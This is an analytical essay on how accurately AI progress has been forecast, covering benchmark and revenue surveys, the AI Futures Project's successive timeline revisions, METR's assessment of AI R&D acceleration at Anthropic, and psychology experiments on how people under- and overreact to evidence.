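The forecasts beat the no-change rule easily on all five benchmarks and on revenue. On public concern, the no-change rule did better.

The forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, partly because two opposite errors offset each other. OpenAI announced o3's score of about 25% while the survey was open. The median forecast among people who answered before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual score, and the median among those who answered afterwards was about 10% above it. Epoch sees the second error as a slight overreaction to o3. That may be right, but the two medians come from different groups of people, so they don't show that anyone revised too far.

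On Cybench, some respondents thought the tasks were hard and didn't look at the trend. Others expected companies not to publish high scores, because skill at hacking would attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents argued that companies were working hard to improve their scores and that benchmark scores usually approach the maximum quickly once progress begins. Epoch thinks both arguments were sound and isn't sure why the score stopped at 81%.

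The revenue forecast was about half the true figure, partly because the survey's starting figure was for OpenAI alone and dated from August 2024. A better estimate of the three companies' annualised revenue at the end of that year was $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the better estimate gives $19.2 billion, and revenue grew nearly fivefold. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that a scenario written to depict very fast progress came much closer for OpenAI alone, predicting $18 billion when the actual figure was about $20 billion.

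Some respondents also gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. For each benchmark, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the answer, compared with 58% for revenue. All 111 revenue ranges concerned the same number, so they show how widely people shared the mistake rather than how often they make such mistakes.

The survey also asked about OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons risk would rise from "medium" to "high", and the organisers judged that it had. Many respondents had doubted that models could meaningfully help people with only basic training.

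### An early look at 2026

AI Digest repeated the survey for 2026. It closed on 25 January, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, and final scores won't be available until the year ends. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the 2025 contest, published her own forecasts in January, and some have already proved too low.

Cotra expected the longest AI time horizon at a 50% success rate to reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, up from about five hours in January. In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 14.5 hours, which it lowered to about 12 in March after fixing a bug in its calculations. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra raised her guess to more than 100 hours. METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5 to 66 hours, but she thought another ten months of progress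 would easily take AI past 24.

Her article shows how much a trend baseline depends on the years one chooses. The time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and extending that trend gives 16 hours by the end of 2026. Using the trend since 2024 gives 43 hours, and using only 2025 gives 54. Cotra had started from the slowest trend, rounded its result up to 20 hours, and added a little in case progress had sped up. She now thinks she should have relied on the most recent year. This forecast may be impossible to score exactly, because METR has few tasks long enough to measure such horizons.

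The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, provides a cleaner comparison. In January the top score was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra forecast 169 for the end of 2026, almost exactly what the trend implied. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported a score of 174, above both the forecast and the trend with seven weeks left in the year. Cotra also forecast $110 billion in combined annualised revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion by July.

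A year earlier, Cotra's forecasts had been too high for every benchmark except FrontierMath. Her benchmark errors therefore changed direction between 2025 and 2026. But her revenue forecast for 2025 was much too low, and her forecast for 2026 probably will be too.

### Better forecasts or different forecasters

In a few cases, forecasters' errors shrank from one round to the next, as they should if forecasters learned from each round. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on both language benchmarks in 2022 and on only one of the two in 2023. Steinhardt also improved. Todd says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected his mistakes about benchmarks and the recent trend at the end of 2025.

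Other comparisons suggest that forecasts did not improve. In a smaller Metaculus contest that began in late 2019, a mix of leading forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.77 on Prieto's logarithmic score, well above the 0.70 of the later tournament, though the questions were different. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's XPT underestimated benchmark progress, and so did the experts on its newer panel, LEAP. The LEAP experts' median forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2026 was 14%, but the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a model scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

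The AI Digest survey had the most accurate benchmark forecasts, but it also had new participants, enthusiasts who followed AI closely. They forecast only one year ahead, whereas the XPT's forecasters had to look two or three years ahead. The shorter horizon may matter less than it seems, because Prieto found that forecasting over shorter periods did not improve accuracy on Metaculus.

Within the AI Digest group, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted benchmark results no better than people who expected it later, and if anything slightly worse. Close attention to recent results may have helped the group more than optimism about the long run. But nearly everyone in the group was optimistic by ordinary standards, so the survey doesn't show how real sceptics would have done.

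Steinhardt, Todd and Cotra are the clearest cases of people changing their beliefs after seeing their errors, because each explained what had gone wrong. However, all three chose to publish their results, and forecasters who learned nothing have less reason to do so. For the larger groups, most of the apparent improvement could come from a change of participants. A contest could distinguish this from learning by scoring returning forecasters and newcomers separately on the same questions. If the returning forecasters' errors had shrunk since the previous round while newcomers still made the old mistakes, learning would be the likely reason, unless the worst forecasters had dropped out.

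## Timelines to full automation, revised in public

Most of the contests collected one answer per person for each question. The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes new dates for the same few milestones every few months and gives its reasons for each change. The record covers only a handful of people, but it shows how an individual's forecast changes over time, which most surveys and contests do not.

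### Milestones that sound alike

The group defines an *Automated Coder* as an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A company has a *superhuman AI researcher* when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* (TED-AI) is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's dates for AGI refer to TED-AI, which, unlike HLMI, doesn't have to do physical work.

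In August 2026 Kokotajlo expected the Automated Coder in November 2027 and the superhuman researcher around the end of 2028. Anyone who confused the two milestones would wrongly think he had revised his forecast by about a year.

### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues in April 2025, describes a future in which AI takes over coding and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The team thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their median estimates were later. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the team kept the original dates partly because changing them would have been annoying, and readers should treat the story as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

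In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released its *AI Futures Model*, which put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less in the meantime. Several newspapers reported a dramatic retreat. The group objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that some of them had compared the old most likely year with a new median. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030.

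The forecasters also adjust the model's output for things they think it leaves out. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland put the arrival of the Automated Coder about a year and a half later than the model did.

The forecast dates moved earlier again in April 2026. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their main evidence was METR's time horizon, which Kokotajlo now thought was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Lifland thought it was doubling every 4.5 months.

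The model Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo, so he lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years of human work to one. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it takes a little over six months to grow from one year to three. More than a third of his revision may therefore have come from this change and not from faster progress. He may be right that one year is enough, but it is a personal judgment that outsiders can't easily check.

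*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) described its dates as only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was now November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. Brendan Halstead, forecasting for the first time, said January 2029. Kokotajlo's change was larger than "slightly" suggests. In mid-August, the date he had given in April was about 22 months away and his new one was 15 months away, so he had cut the remaining wait by about a third.

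The group had added two methods to the one based on time horizons. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other extrapolates *uplift*, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. In its simplest form, the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that the doubling time was five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

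log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

This gives May 2028. The full versions of all three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they admit they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

The August update also clarified that the dates assume companies go as fast as is technically feasible. Some of the forecasters had already been assuming this, but the group hadn't thought much about it. Part of the change in their dates since April could therefore come from answering a different question.

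### Reality at 65% speed

*AI 2027* contained enough numerical predictions for the AI Futures Project to check it against events. For each prediction, the group calculated how fast events were moving as a percentage of the scenario's pace, so 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast. The overall figure was about 65% in February 2026. A preliminary update in July raised it to 75%, and in August the group gave a range of 70% to 90%.

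The group got 65% by averaging across categories of prediction. When every prediction counts equally, the February mean is 75% and the median is 84%. The choice of average therefore changed the result at least as much as the next five months of data did.

The measured pace also depends on the baseline. METR's time horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical fast run of the forecasters' April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve they had published, which contained an error.

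A critic at Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. The group's own estimate of how much AI was speeding up software research, the measure closest to real usefulness, was only 17% of what it had predicted. Part of this gap arose because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. The group replied that AI companies' revenue, another sign of real usefulness, had since overtaken the scenario's projection.

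Grading also let the group forecast in another way, by stretching the scenario's dates to fit the observed pace. In April, progress at 65% of the scenario's pace implied an Automated Coder in 2028. In August, a pace of 75% implied mid-2027.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, a small METR team examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate.

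METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 points a year after that, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave a ratio of 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

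Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

Five days later the AI Futures Project revised its dates again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

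They took METR's findings to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it had historically. This fits a simple calculation, since 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 1.7. With METR's figure of 1.4, the same calculation gives 1.3. A speed-up of 1.7 would put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*, on a measure close to the one on which it had lagged badly in February.

In August, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the group's model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. Forecasters should revise a lot when they see something they thought so unlikely, so the size of the change wasn't a fault in itself, though perhaps they should have expected the speed-up.

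Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought that anyone who made a major revision because of METR's report had probably already made a mistake. People inside the AI companies had been saying for some time that progress was speeding up. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 alongside its model Claude Opus 5.5.

The August forecast came too early to use Anthropic's estimate, though the group could have revised its dates at the end of September. The broader criticism is stronger. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues had written that they didn't put much weight on company researchers who expected automated research soon. Discounting people who benefit from sounding optimistic is sensible, but the model's 4% hardly allowed for the possibility that they were right. The forecasters might have given a higher figure themselves,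 but they hadn't published one.

The group couldn't settle why its model had been wrong. For the new forecast, it kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, and their median date for a superhuman researcher was February 2027. This date is somewhat suspect because it comes from the small share of simulations with the model's most extreme assumptions. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

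### Counting one forecaster's revisions

Lifland's median dates for AGI make a convenient series to test, because he has also recorded why he changed most of them:

| Forecast made | Median for AGI | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | – | – |
| July 2022 | 2050 | Earlier | Had underestimated scores on MATH and MMLU |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Earlier | Probably faster progress than expected, such as GPT-4 |
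| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Earlier | Partly time spent with people who expected AGI sooner |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Earlier | Early results from the group's first model |
| April 2025 | 2031 | Earlier | Later versions of that model |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Later | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI slowed programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Later | Early results from the group's new model |
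| January 2026 | January 2035 | None beyond rounding | – |
| April 2026 | About mid-2033 | Earlier | Faster growth in time horizons |

Six of the eight changes moved the date earlier and two moved it later. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 29% of the time.

The order of the changes can also be tested. Lifland moved his forecast earlier five times, then later twice, then earlier once, which makes three runs. Six "earlier" and two "later" changes can be arranged in 28 ways, and eight of these (again 29%) have three runs or fewer. Someone who always guessed that his next change would go the same way as his last would have been right five times out of seven. This is weak evidence of serial bias, because someone guessing by coin toss would do at least as well 23% of the time.

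So few changes were unlikely to reveal a bias. If Lifland tended to repeat the direction of his last change two times out of three, he would have only a 6% chance of repeating it all seven times, which is what it would take to rule out luck at the usual 5% level. An 80% chance of detecting that bias would require about 55 pairs of successive changes, or nearly 14 years of quarterly updates.

Kokotajlo's revisions look less random. His median for AGI fell from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 in December 2022 and stayed there for two years. It then rose in four steps to December 2030, before falling to about mid-2029 in April 2026. These nine changes form only three runs of moves in the same direction, and a random order would produce so few runs 7% of the time. But the group reconstructed the first two medians from probabilities he had given for 2040, and the last two upward steps were small and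 only about two months apart. Leaving out the reconstructed medians and treating those two steps as one raises the figure to 30%.

These are also median dates, which can drift even when the forecaster has made no mistake. Probabilities for a fixed year are better, and Lifland has given a few. In 2021 he gave transformative AI a little over a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. By July 2022 he had raised this to about 20%, and his January 2026 median implies slightly more than 50% by the same year for AGI, which is not exactly the same milestone. In 2021 he should have given his probability at most about a one-in-five chance of rising that far. One such rise could easily be bad luck.

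### Metaculus returns to April 2030

Since August 2020, Metaculus has asked when someone will announce the first general AI system. The system must be able to assemble a model car, among other things, so this milestone requires more physical skill than TED-AI does.

In an early-2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), the median forecast was 4 April 2030. It was September 2032 in a copy Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026, and 15 April 2030 in late 2026. In less than two years, the median moved nearly two and a half years later, then returned to within two weeks of where it started.

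The first and last dates are similar, but the forecast moved in between. Nobody yet knows which date was most accurate, so the similarity doesn't show that the forecasters should have ignored the news along the way. The change was also modest compared with their uncertainty. In early 2025, the middle half of the crowd's distribution ran from October 2026 to April 2038. Some of the movement may have come from newcomers, as the number of forecasters grew from about 1,500 to about 1,900.

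In the years before 2025, Metaculus forecasters moved their predictions much earlier, at least on an easier question about "weakly general" AI that opened in January 2020. Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023) reported an expected date of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the date forecast in early 2020. By mid-2025, the median on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had moved later, to May 2027.

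### Turning at the same time

Other forecasters changed direction at about the same times. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts forecasts from 13 named people, FutureSearch itself and Metaculus. All had given at least two dates for something close to the automation of most purely cognitive work. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Metaculus, Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford moved theirs later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

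The chart reflects a good deal of judgment by its author, who decided which definitions were similar enough to include and rounded the time of each forecast to one of four points. People may be more likely to publish a new date when they change their minds, so the chart probably leaves out some who saw the same news and kept their forecasts the same.

Even so, the reversals are evidence against the simplest kind of serial bias, in which forecasters keep moving their dates earlier because each revision is too small. Dates got earlier in 2023 and 2024, but among these forecasters only Todd's continued to do so in 2025.

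Underreaction is still possible. Forecasters who react slowly also change direction when the news does, but they do it late and then keep moving in the new direction for some time, which would produce long runs of revisions with few reversals. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's series look somewhat like this, but they are too short to rule out chance.

The shared timing isn't conclusive either, because many of these people were using the same evidence. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published by Redwood Research in August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt assumed that the time horizon would double every 170 days and calculated that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. Kokotajlo recommended Greenblatt's analysis that month, when he gave the end of 2029 as his median for AGI. At the four-month doubling time that Kokotajlo adopted in April 2026,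 the same growth would take a little under three years. METR measured the time horizons behind both estimates and carried out the assessment that led to the November revision. If METR's measurements are off, many forecasts will be off in the same direction.

The forecasters also influence one another. Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025 because an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic convinced him. In August 2026, surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested to him that uplift minus one was doubling about every 3.5 months. He used five months instead, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower. With 3.5 months, his simple calculation would have given November 2027 instead of May 2028.

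That deference may have made Kokotajlo's forecast worse. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026, well below what the group later inferred from METR's assessment. But it is generally reasonable to listen to well-informed colleagues, and one case doesn't show that Kokotajlo was wrong to do so.

All four of these people and Thomas Larsen, another co-writer of *AI 2027*, appear on FutureSearch's chart. Metaculus, which is also on the chart, lists the group's November update among the "key factors" for its own question. The chart's 15 entries may therefore amount to only a few independent opinions.

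A group's average forecast could also become predictable if some members wait to see what others say, just as it does when members hear the news at different times. An analyst could look for this by checking whether the same people usually move first and the others then move towards them. That would require the exact date of each forecast, which FutureSearch's rounding removes.

In April 2026 the chart's author admitted to sensing which way the next revision would go, and considered that a reason to revise immediately.

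## Why revisions may fall short: experiments on how people update

If a forecaster can sense which way their next revision will go, something must be keeping them from making it now. Psychologists and economists have studied this by giving people evidence and measuring how far they change their minds. People updated too little under some conditions and too much under others, so these experiments explain slow revisions about AI only if forecasting AI resembles the conditions under which people updated too little.

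### One blue ball

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, tested how well people notice that a process has changed. A computer drew balls from a "red" urn, which held mostly red balls. Before each draw, there was a fixed chance that the computer would switch permanently to a "blue" urn, which held mostly blue balls. After each of ten draws, 40 people estimated the probability that the switch had happened. They knew what both urns held and how likely a switch was, so they had enough information to calculate the correct probability.

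Suppose 90% of the balls in the blue urn are blue, compared with 10% in the red urn, and the chance of a switch before each draw is 20%. If the first ball is blue, the probability that the computer has switched is

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69%

If the shares are 60% and 40% and the chance of a switch is 2%, the same blue ball makes a switch only 3% likely. People adjusted for such differences, but not enough. With the clearest evidence and the most frequent switches, a blue ball should typically have raised their estimate of the probability of a switch by 23 points, but they raised it by 12. With the least clear evidence and the rarest switches, they should have raised it by about 6 points, but raised it by 2.

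Those figures alone don't show that people react least to clear evidence, because 2 out of 6 is a smaller share than 12 out of 23. For a fairer comparison, Massey and Wu ran a second experiment with sequences of balls for which the right final answer was about 40%, 50% or 60% in every condition. The 32 participants still tended to answer too low when the urns were very different and switches were common, and too high when the urns were similar and switches were rare.

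In a third experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball. They should have started saying "blue" once the blue urn was more likely than not. When the evidence was clear and switches were frequent, they waited on average until its probability was 90%. When the evidence was unclear and switches were rare, they said "blue" at 11%. Massey and Wu conclude that people pay attention to the balls they see and neglect how clear the evidence is and how often the urn switches. People reacted too little in 11 of the 12 conditions of the first experiment, but in the third they changed their predictions 42% more often than they should have, and Massey and Wu don't claim that people generally react too little.

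The superforecasters may have made the same mistake when they raised their MATH forecasts too little after Google's model jumped from about 7% to 50%. The jump was clear evidence in a field where methods change often. But nobody had told them how often AI trends break, so it is impossible to calculate how far they should have raised their forecasts.

### Weak cards and strong cards

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, varied only the strength of the evidence, using 16 levels. A computer chose between two equally likely decks and showed one card from the chosen deck, and 500 people gave the probability of each deck. People raised the probability of a deck too much when the card should have moved it from 50% to less than 60%, and too little when the card should have moved it to more than about two-thirds. The estimated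 point where overreaction changed to underreaction was 64%.

The researchers measured strength in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of a probability divided by what is left over:

log-odds of *p* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A probability of 50% has a log-odds of zero, and the log-odds grows without limit as the probability approaches 100%. In their fitted formula, people treat a card of strength *S* as if its strength were 0.88 × *S*⁰·⁷⁶. According to this formula, a card that should move someone from 50% to 95% moves them to about 88%, while a card that should move them from 50% to 50.5% moves them to about 51.1%, more than twice as far as it should.

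Earlier researchers had mostly reported underreaction, perhaps because they hadn't tested weak signals. A 2019 survey of the field listed more than 500 sets of experimental conditions with this kind of signal, and Augenblick and colleagues found that none used a signal that was less than 60% accurate.

Card games are artificial and the rewards were small, so the team also studied prices from more than 20,000 sporting events and from options on the S&P 500 share index. They compared how much prices moved with how much uncertainty fell, as Augenblick and Rabin had done. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and a typical day's news revealed little about it, and too little when the outcome was close. For the options, the shift from too much movement to too little came about two weeks before they expired. If AI forecasters behave like these traders, they will overreact to minor news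 about distant milestones and underreact to major news about a benchmark question that closes next month.

### Doubling and doubling again

Some measures of AI progress, such as the time horizon, double at a fairly steady rate. People are bad at continuing such a series by intuition. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* gives the main result of experiments that Wagenaar and Sagaria published in 1975. When a series grew by a factor of *e*ᵇ at each step, people continued it roughly as if the exponent were less than a fifth of *b*, and showing them more of the series did not help. If a series doubles at every step, someone using a fifth of the true exponent would expect it to grow by about 15% a step. After five steps, they would expect it to be twice as large, when it should be 32 times as large.

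In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar found that people made much smaller errors when a series was inverted so that it shrank exponentially instead of growing, although only about a quarter of those who saw the figures as numbers met the statistical standard. AI progress can often be described as growth or as decline. For example, if a system's chance of making a fatal mistake is the same in every minute of a task, doubling its time horizon means halving that chance.

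Kokotajlo, Lifland and Cotra calculated with doubling times, so they can't have made this mistake in its crude form. It is more likely in surveys that ask for a quick answer. It could also explain why the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected spending on AI training to grow so slowly, though they may instead have thought that investors would run out of patience.

### Thirty-eight points, or 3.5 in log-odds

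A benchmark score can't keep doubling, because it can't exceed 100%. Forecasters therefore have to decide what progress at the same pace would mean. The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 40% in about a year. Another gain of 38 percentage points would bring it to 78%. In log-odds, the score rose by 3.5, from −3.9 to −0.4, and another gain of 3.5 would bring it to about 96%.

Log-odds are a natural scale if systems solve the problems below their level of ability and most problems are moderately difficult. A steady rise in ability then adds few solved problems at first, many in the middle and few at the end. If the difficulties follow a logistic distribution, which is a bell-shaped curve, equal gains in ability produce equal gains in log-odds.

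The starting score matters as much as the scale. OpenAI had reported roughly 24% for o3 by December 2024, though Epoch later measured only about 10% for the released version. All the forecasts below start from one of these scores, assume that it rose to 40% by the end of 2025, and repeat the gain once:

| Starting score | Same gain in points | Same gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 78% | 96% |
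| 10% | 70% | 80% |
| 24% | 56% | 58% |

AI had reached 94% by September 2026, so the forecast of 96% was the closest. But the 2% figure understated what models could do, because Epoch tightly limited attempts and text. Someone who forecast 96% on this basis would have been right partly because of a measurement problem.

Extrapolating in log-odds is not always more accurate than extending a straight line. If the MATH record had kept rising at its pace up to Minerva, it would have reached 89% by June 2023 when extrapolated in log-odds, and 85% on a straight line. The actual record was 69.6%. Log-odds extrapolation is also unreliable when some of a benchmark's questions are faulty, because the score then stops short of 100%.

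### Halfway between two trends

Todd's August 2025 forecast for FrontierMath was far too low, and he misjudged both the scale and the trend. He said that doubling a score is an equally large step from any starting score, which is nearly true in log-odds when scores are low.

Using log-odds would not have been enough, because progress sped up. From o3's 24%, the log-odds rose by about 0.75 during 2025 and then by about 3.2 in the first nine months of 2026. A forecaster who correctly predicted the score for the end of 2025 and then assumed the same pace would have forecast far too low a score for 2026. Todd also admits he gave too little weight to the possibility of further acceleration.

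Setting his forecasts halfway between the older, slower trend and the faster one was reasonable at first, because in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. The mistake is to stay halfway for too long. Suppose an index rises by one point a quarter on the old trend and by two on the new one, with random variation of one point (standard deviation). A forecaster who considers the trends equally likely should predict a rise of 1.5 points. If the index then rises by two points every quarter for a year, the forecaster's probability for the new trend should increase from 50% to 62%, 73%, 82% and 88% over the four quarters, and the predicted rise for the next quarter should end up at 1.88 points.

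All four revisions are upward and the right size. A forecaster who still predicts 1.5 after a year is underreacting. But with twice as much random variation, the probability after the same year should be only 62%, and 1.5 would still be nearly right, so it is hard to say how much Todd should have updated by August 2025.

Todd diagnosed these errors after seeing the results, and people often don't know why they get such problems wrong. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) offered people help with the arithmetic in exponential growth problems. The amount people were willing to pay for this help was barely related to how much it helped them. But Todd's later forecasts somewhat support his diagnosis. Most of his fellow panel members expected AI's time horizon at an 80% success rate to be about three hours at the end of 2026, while he forecast six. It passed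 three hours in the spring. He may since have overcorrected on revenue, forecasting that leading AI companies would reach $225 billion a year by the end of 2026.

Some forecasts are low because the forecaster has a mistaken belief about the world, and no adjustment for psychology would fix them. Todd gave AI little chance of solving a million-dollar mathematics problem partly because he expected a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. Dreyfus also based his claims about chess on a substantive argument.

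### Small steps and broken trends

The best evidence on how good forecasters revise comes from a geopolitical tournament held from 2011 to 2015. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, analysed 515 people's forecasts on 481 questions. On average, people made two forecasts per question and changed their probability by 20 percentage points at a time. Accuracy was highest among those who made frequent, small changes and lowest among those who made rare, large ones. People who had earned the title of superforecaster made about five forecasts per question and changed their probability by 11 points at a time.

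Atanasov and colleagues warn against concluding that taking small steps makes people accurate, because people who took small steps already had better first forecasts and so had less to correct. The researchers also recalculated everyone's last forecasts as if all their changes had been larger or smaller. Making the changes 30% smaller would have worsened the scores by up to 4%, while making them 20% to 30% larger would have improved them by 0.3%. About 65% of the forecasters would have gained from larger changes and 25% from smaller ones. Forecasters thus underreacted slightly, but correcting this would hardly have improved their scores.

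Yet the same forecasts moved too much by Augenblick and Rabin's measure. Poor first forecasts could explain both results. Someone who starts at 90% when 30% would be right, and later drops to 50%, has moved a long way but not far enough.

When a trend breaks, a habit of updating in small steps does little harm to the accuracy of forecasters who revise constantly, but it does more in a yearly survey or a contest that accepts only a few forecasts. Suppose news arrives that should raise a probability from 10% to 50%, where it should then stay for a year, and a forecaster moves 11 points at a time. If they revise every week, they catch up in four weeks, and their average Brier score for the year is only about 1% worse than if they had moved at once. If they revise every quarter, it is about 12% worse.

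The tournament had relatively few surprises to test this on. In 73% of the questions that could be classified, time ran out and the event hadn't happened, which favours people who lower their probabilities gradually. In an appendix that analyses the other questions separately, the advantage of small steps was about a third as large and not statistically significant, though only 165 forecasters had answered enough of these questions to be included. The researchers nevertheless write in the main text that the advantage was significant in every such breakdown, and that they expect the results to hold even with more surprises. They do accept that their findings may not apply where large shifts are much more common, as in sports or drug trials. AI in 2026 may be another such case.

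### A slow group of people who overreact

A group's average forecast can change too slowly even when its members revise too much. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) applied Coibion and Gorodnichenko's regression of forecast errors on forecast revisions to 22 series of professional economic forecasts. For the group averages, 17 of the 22 slopes were positive, which indicates underreaction. For the individual forecasters, 14 of the 22 were negative, which indicates overreaction.

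Their explanation is that each forecaster has some information that the others lack. Forecasters overreact to their own information but can't react to what only the others know. Suppose a hundred people forecast a benchmark score, and the complete evidence warrants raising the forecast by 40 points. Each person sees one piece of that evidence. The pieces suggest anything from a large fall to a very large rise, with an average rise of 40 points. They are so unreliable that each person should move their forecast only a quarter of the way towards what their piece suggests. But people react 50% too strongly, which is about what Bordalo and colleagues estimate for economists, so they move three-eighths of the way.

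Averaging the forecasts cancels out the errors in the separate pieces of evidence, so the group forecast rises by three-eighths of 40 points, or 15. That is much too little, since anyone who had seen all hundred pieces would have moved nearly the full 40. In the regression, the slope would be −0.33 for individuals and about +1.7 for the group. If an organiser persuaded everyone to react correctly to their own evidence, the group forecast would rise by only 10 points and become less accurate. Having people share their evidence would help more.

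This explanation should matter less for AI news that everyone reads on the same day. It applies better to a panel whose members follow different subjects, like the surveyed researchers who didn't know AI had already won at poker. It also applies to unpublished results inside AI companies.

Bordalo and colleagues also found exceptions. Individuals underreacted in their forecasts of unemployment and short-term interest rates. Their forecasts of long-term rates may be closer to the AI record. From the early 1990s to 2016, forecasts of the interest rate on ten-year US government bonds were on average almost half a percentage point too high, probably because forecasters adjusted only partly to a long decline. Yet individuals seem to have overreacted to news about the same rate, though the evidence for this series is weaker. People can evidently overreact to each piece of news and still lag behind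 a decades-long trend.

### From urns to AI

In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2021) gave the same people the same evidence and asked them two kinds of question. People underreacted when they had to infer a hidden state, such as which urn was in use, and overreacted when they had to forecast the next outcome. Forecasting AI involves both kinds of question, so both findings may apply. Deciding whether a faster trend has begun is like identifying the urn, while predicting next year's score is like forecasting the next outcome.

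Bastianello and Imas (2025), in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, summarise evidence that forecasters of economic and financial series mostly overreact, but underreact more when the forecast covers a short period or when changes in the series tend to last. Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues, in *Overreaction and Working Memory*, likewise found in a large experiment with random series that people overreacted to the latest figure, especially when its effects faded quickly and when they had to forecast further ahead.

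By definition, a record benchmark score never falls, so gains in it last. This evidence suggests that people will underreact when they forecast such records a few months ahead and overreact when they forecast distant dates. Past AI forecasts loosely fit this pattern. Forecasts of benchmark scores have often been too low, while Metaculus forecasters pushed their date for general AI more than two years later and then moved it earlier again. But the AI Digest group's median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was almost exactly right, and the Metaculus forecasters may have had good reasons for both changes.

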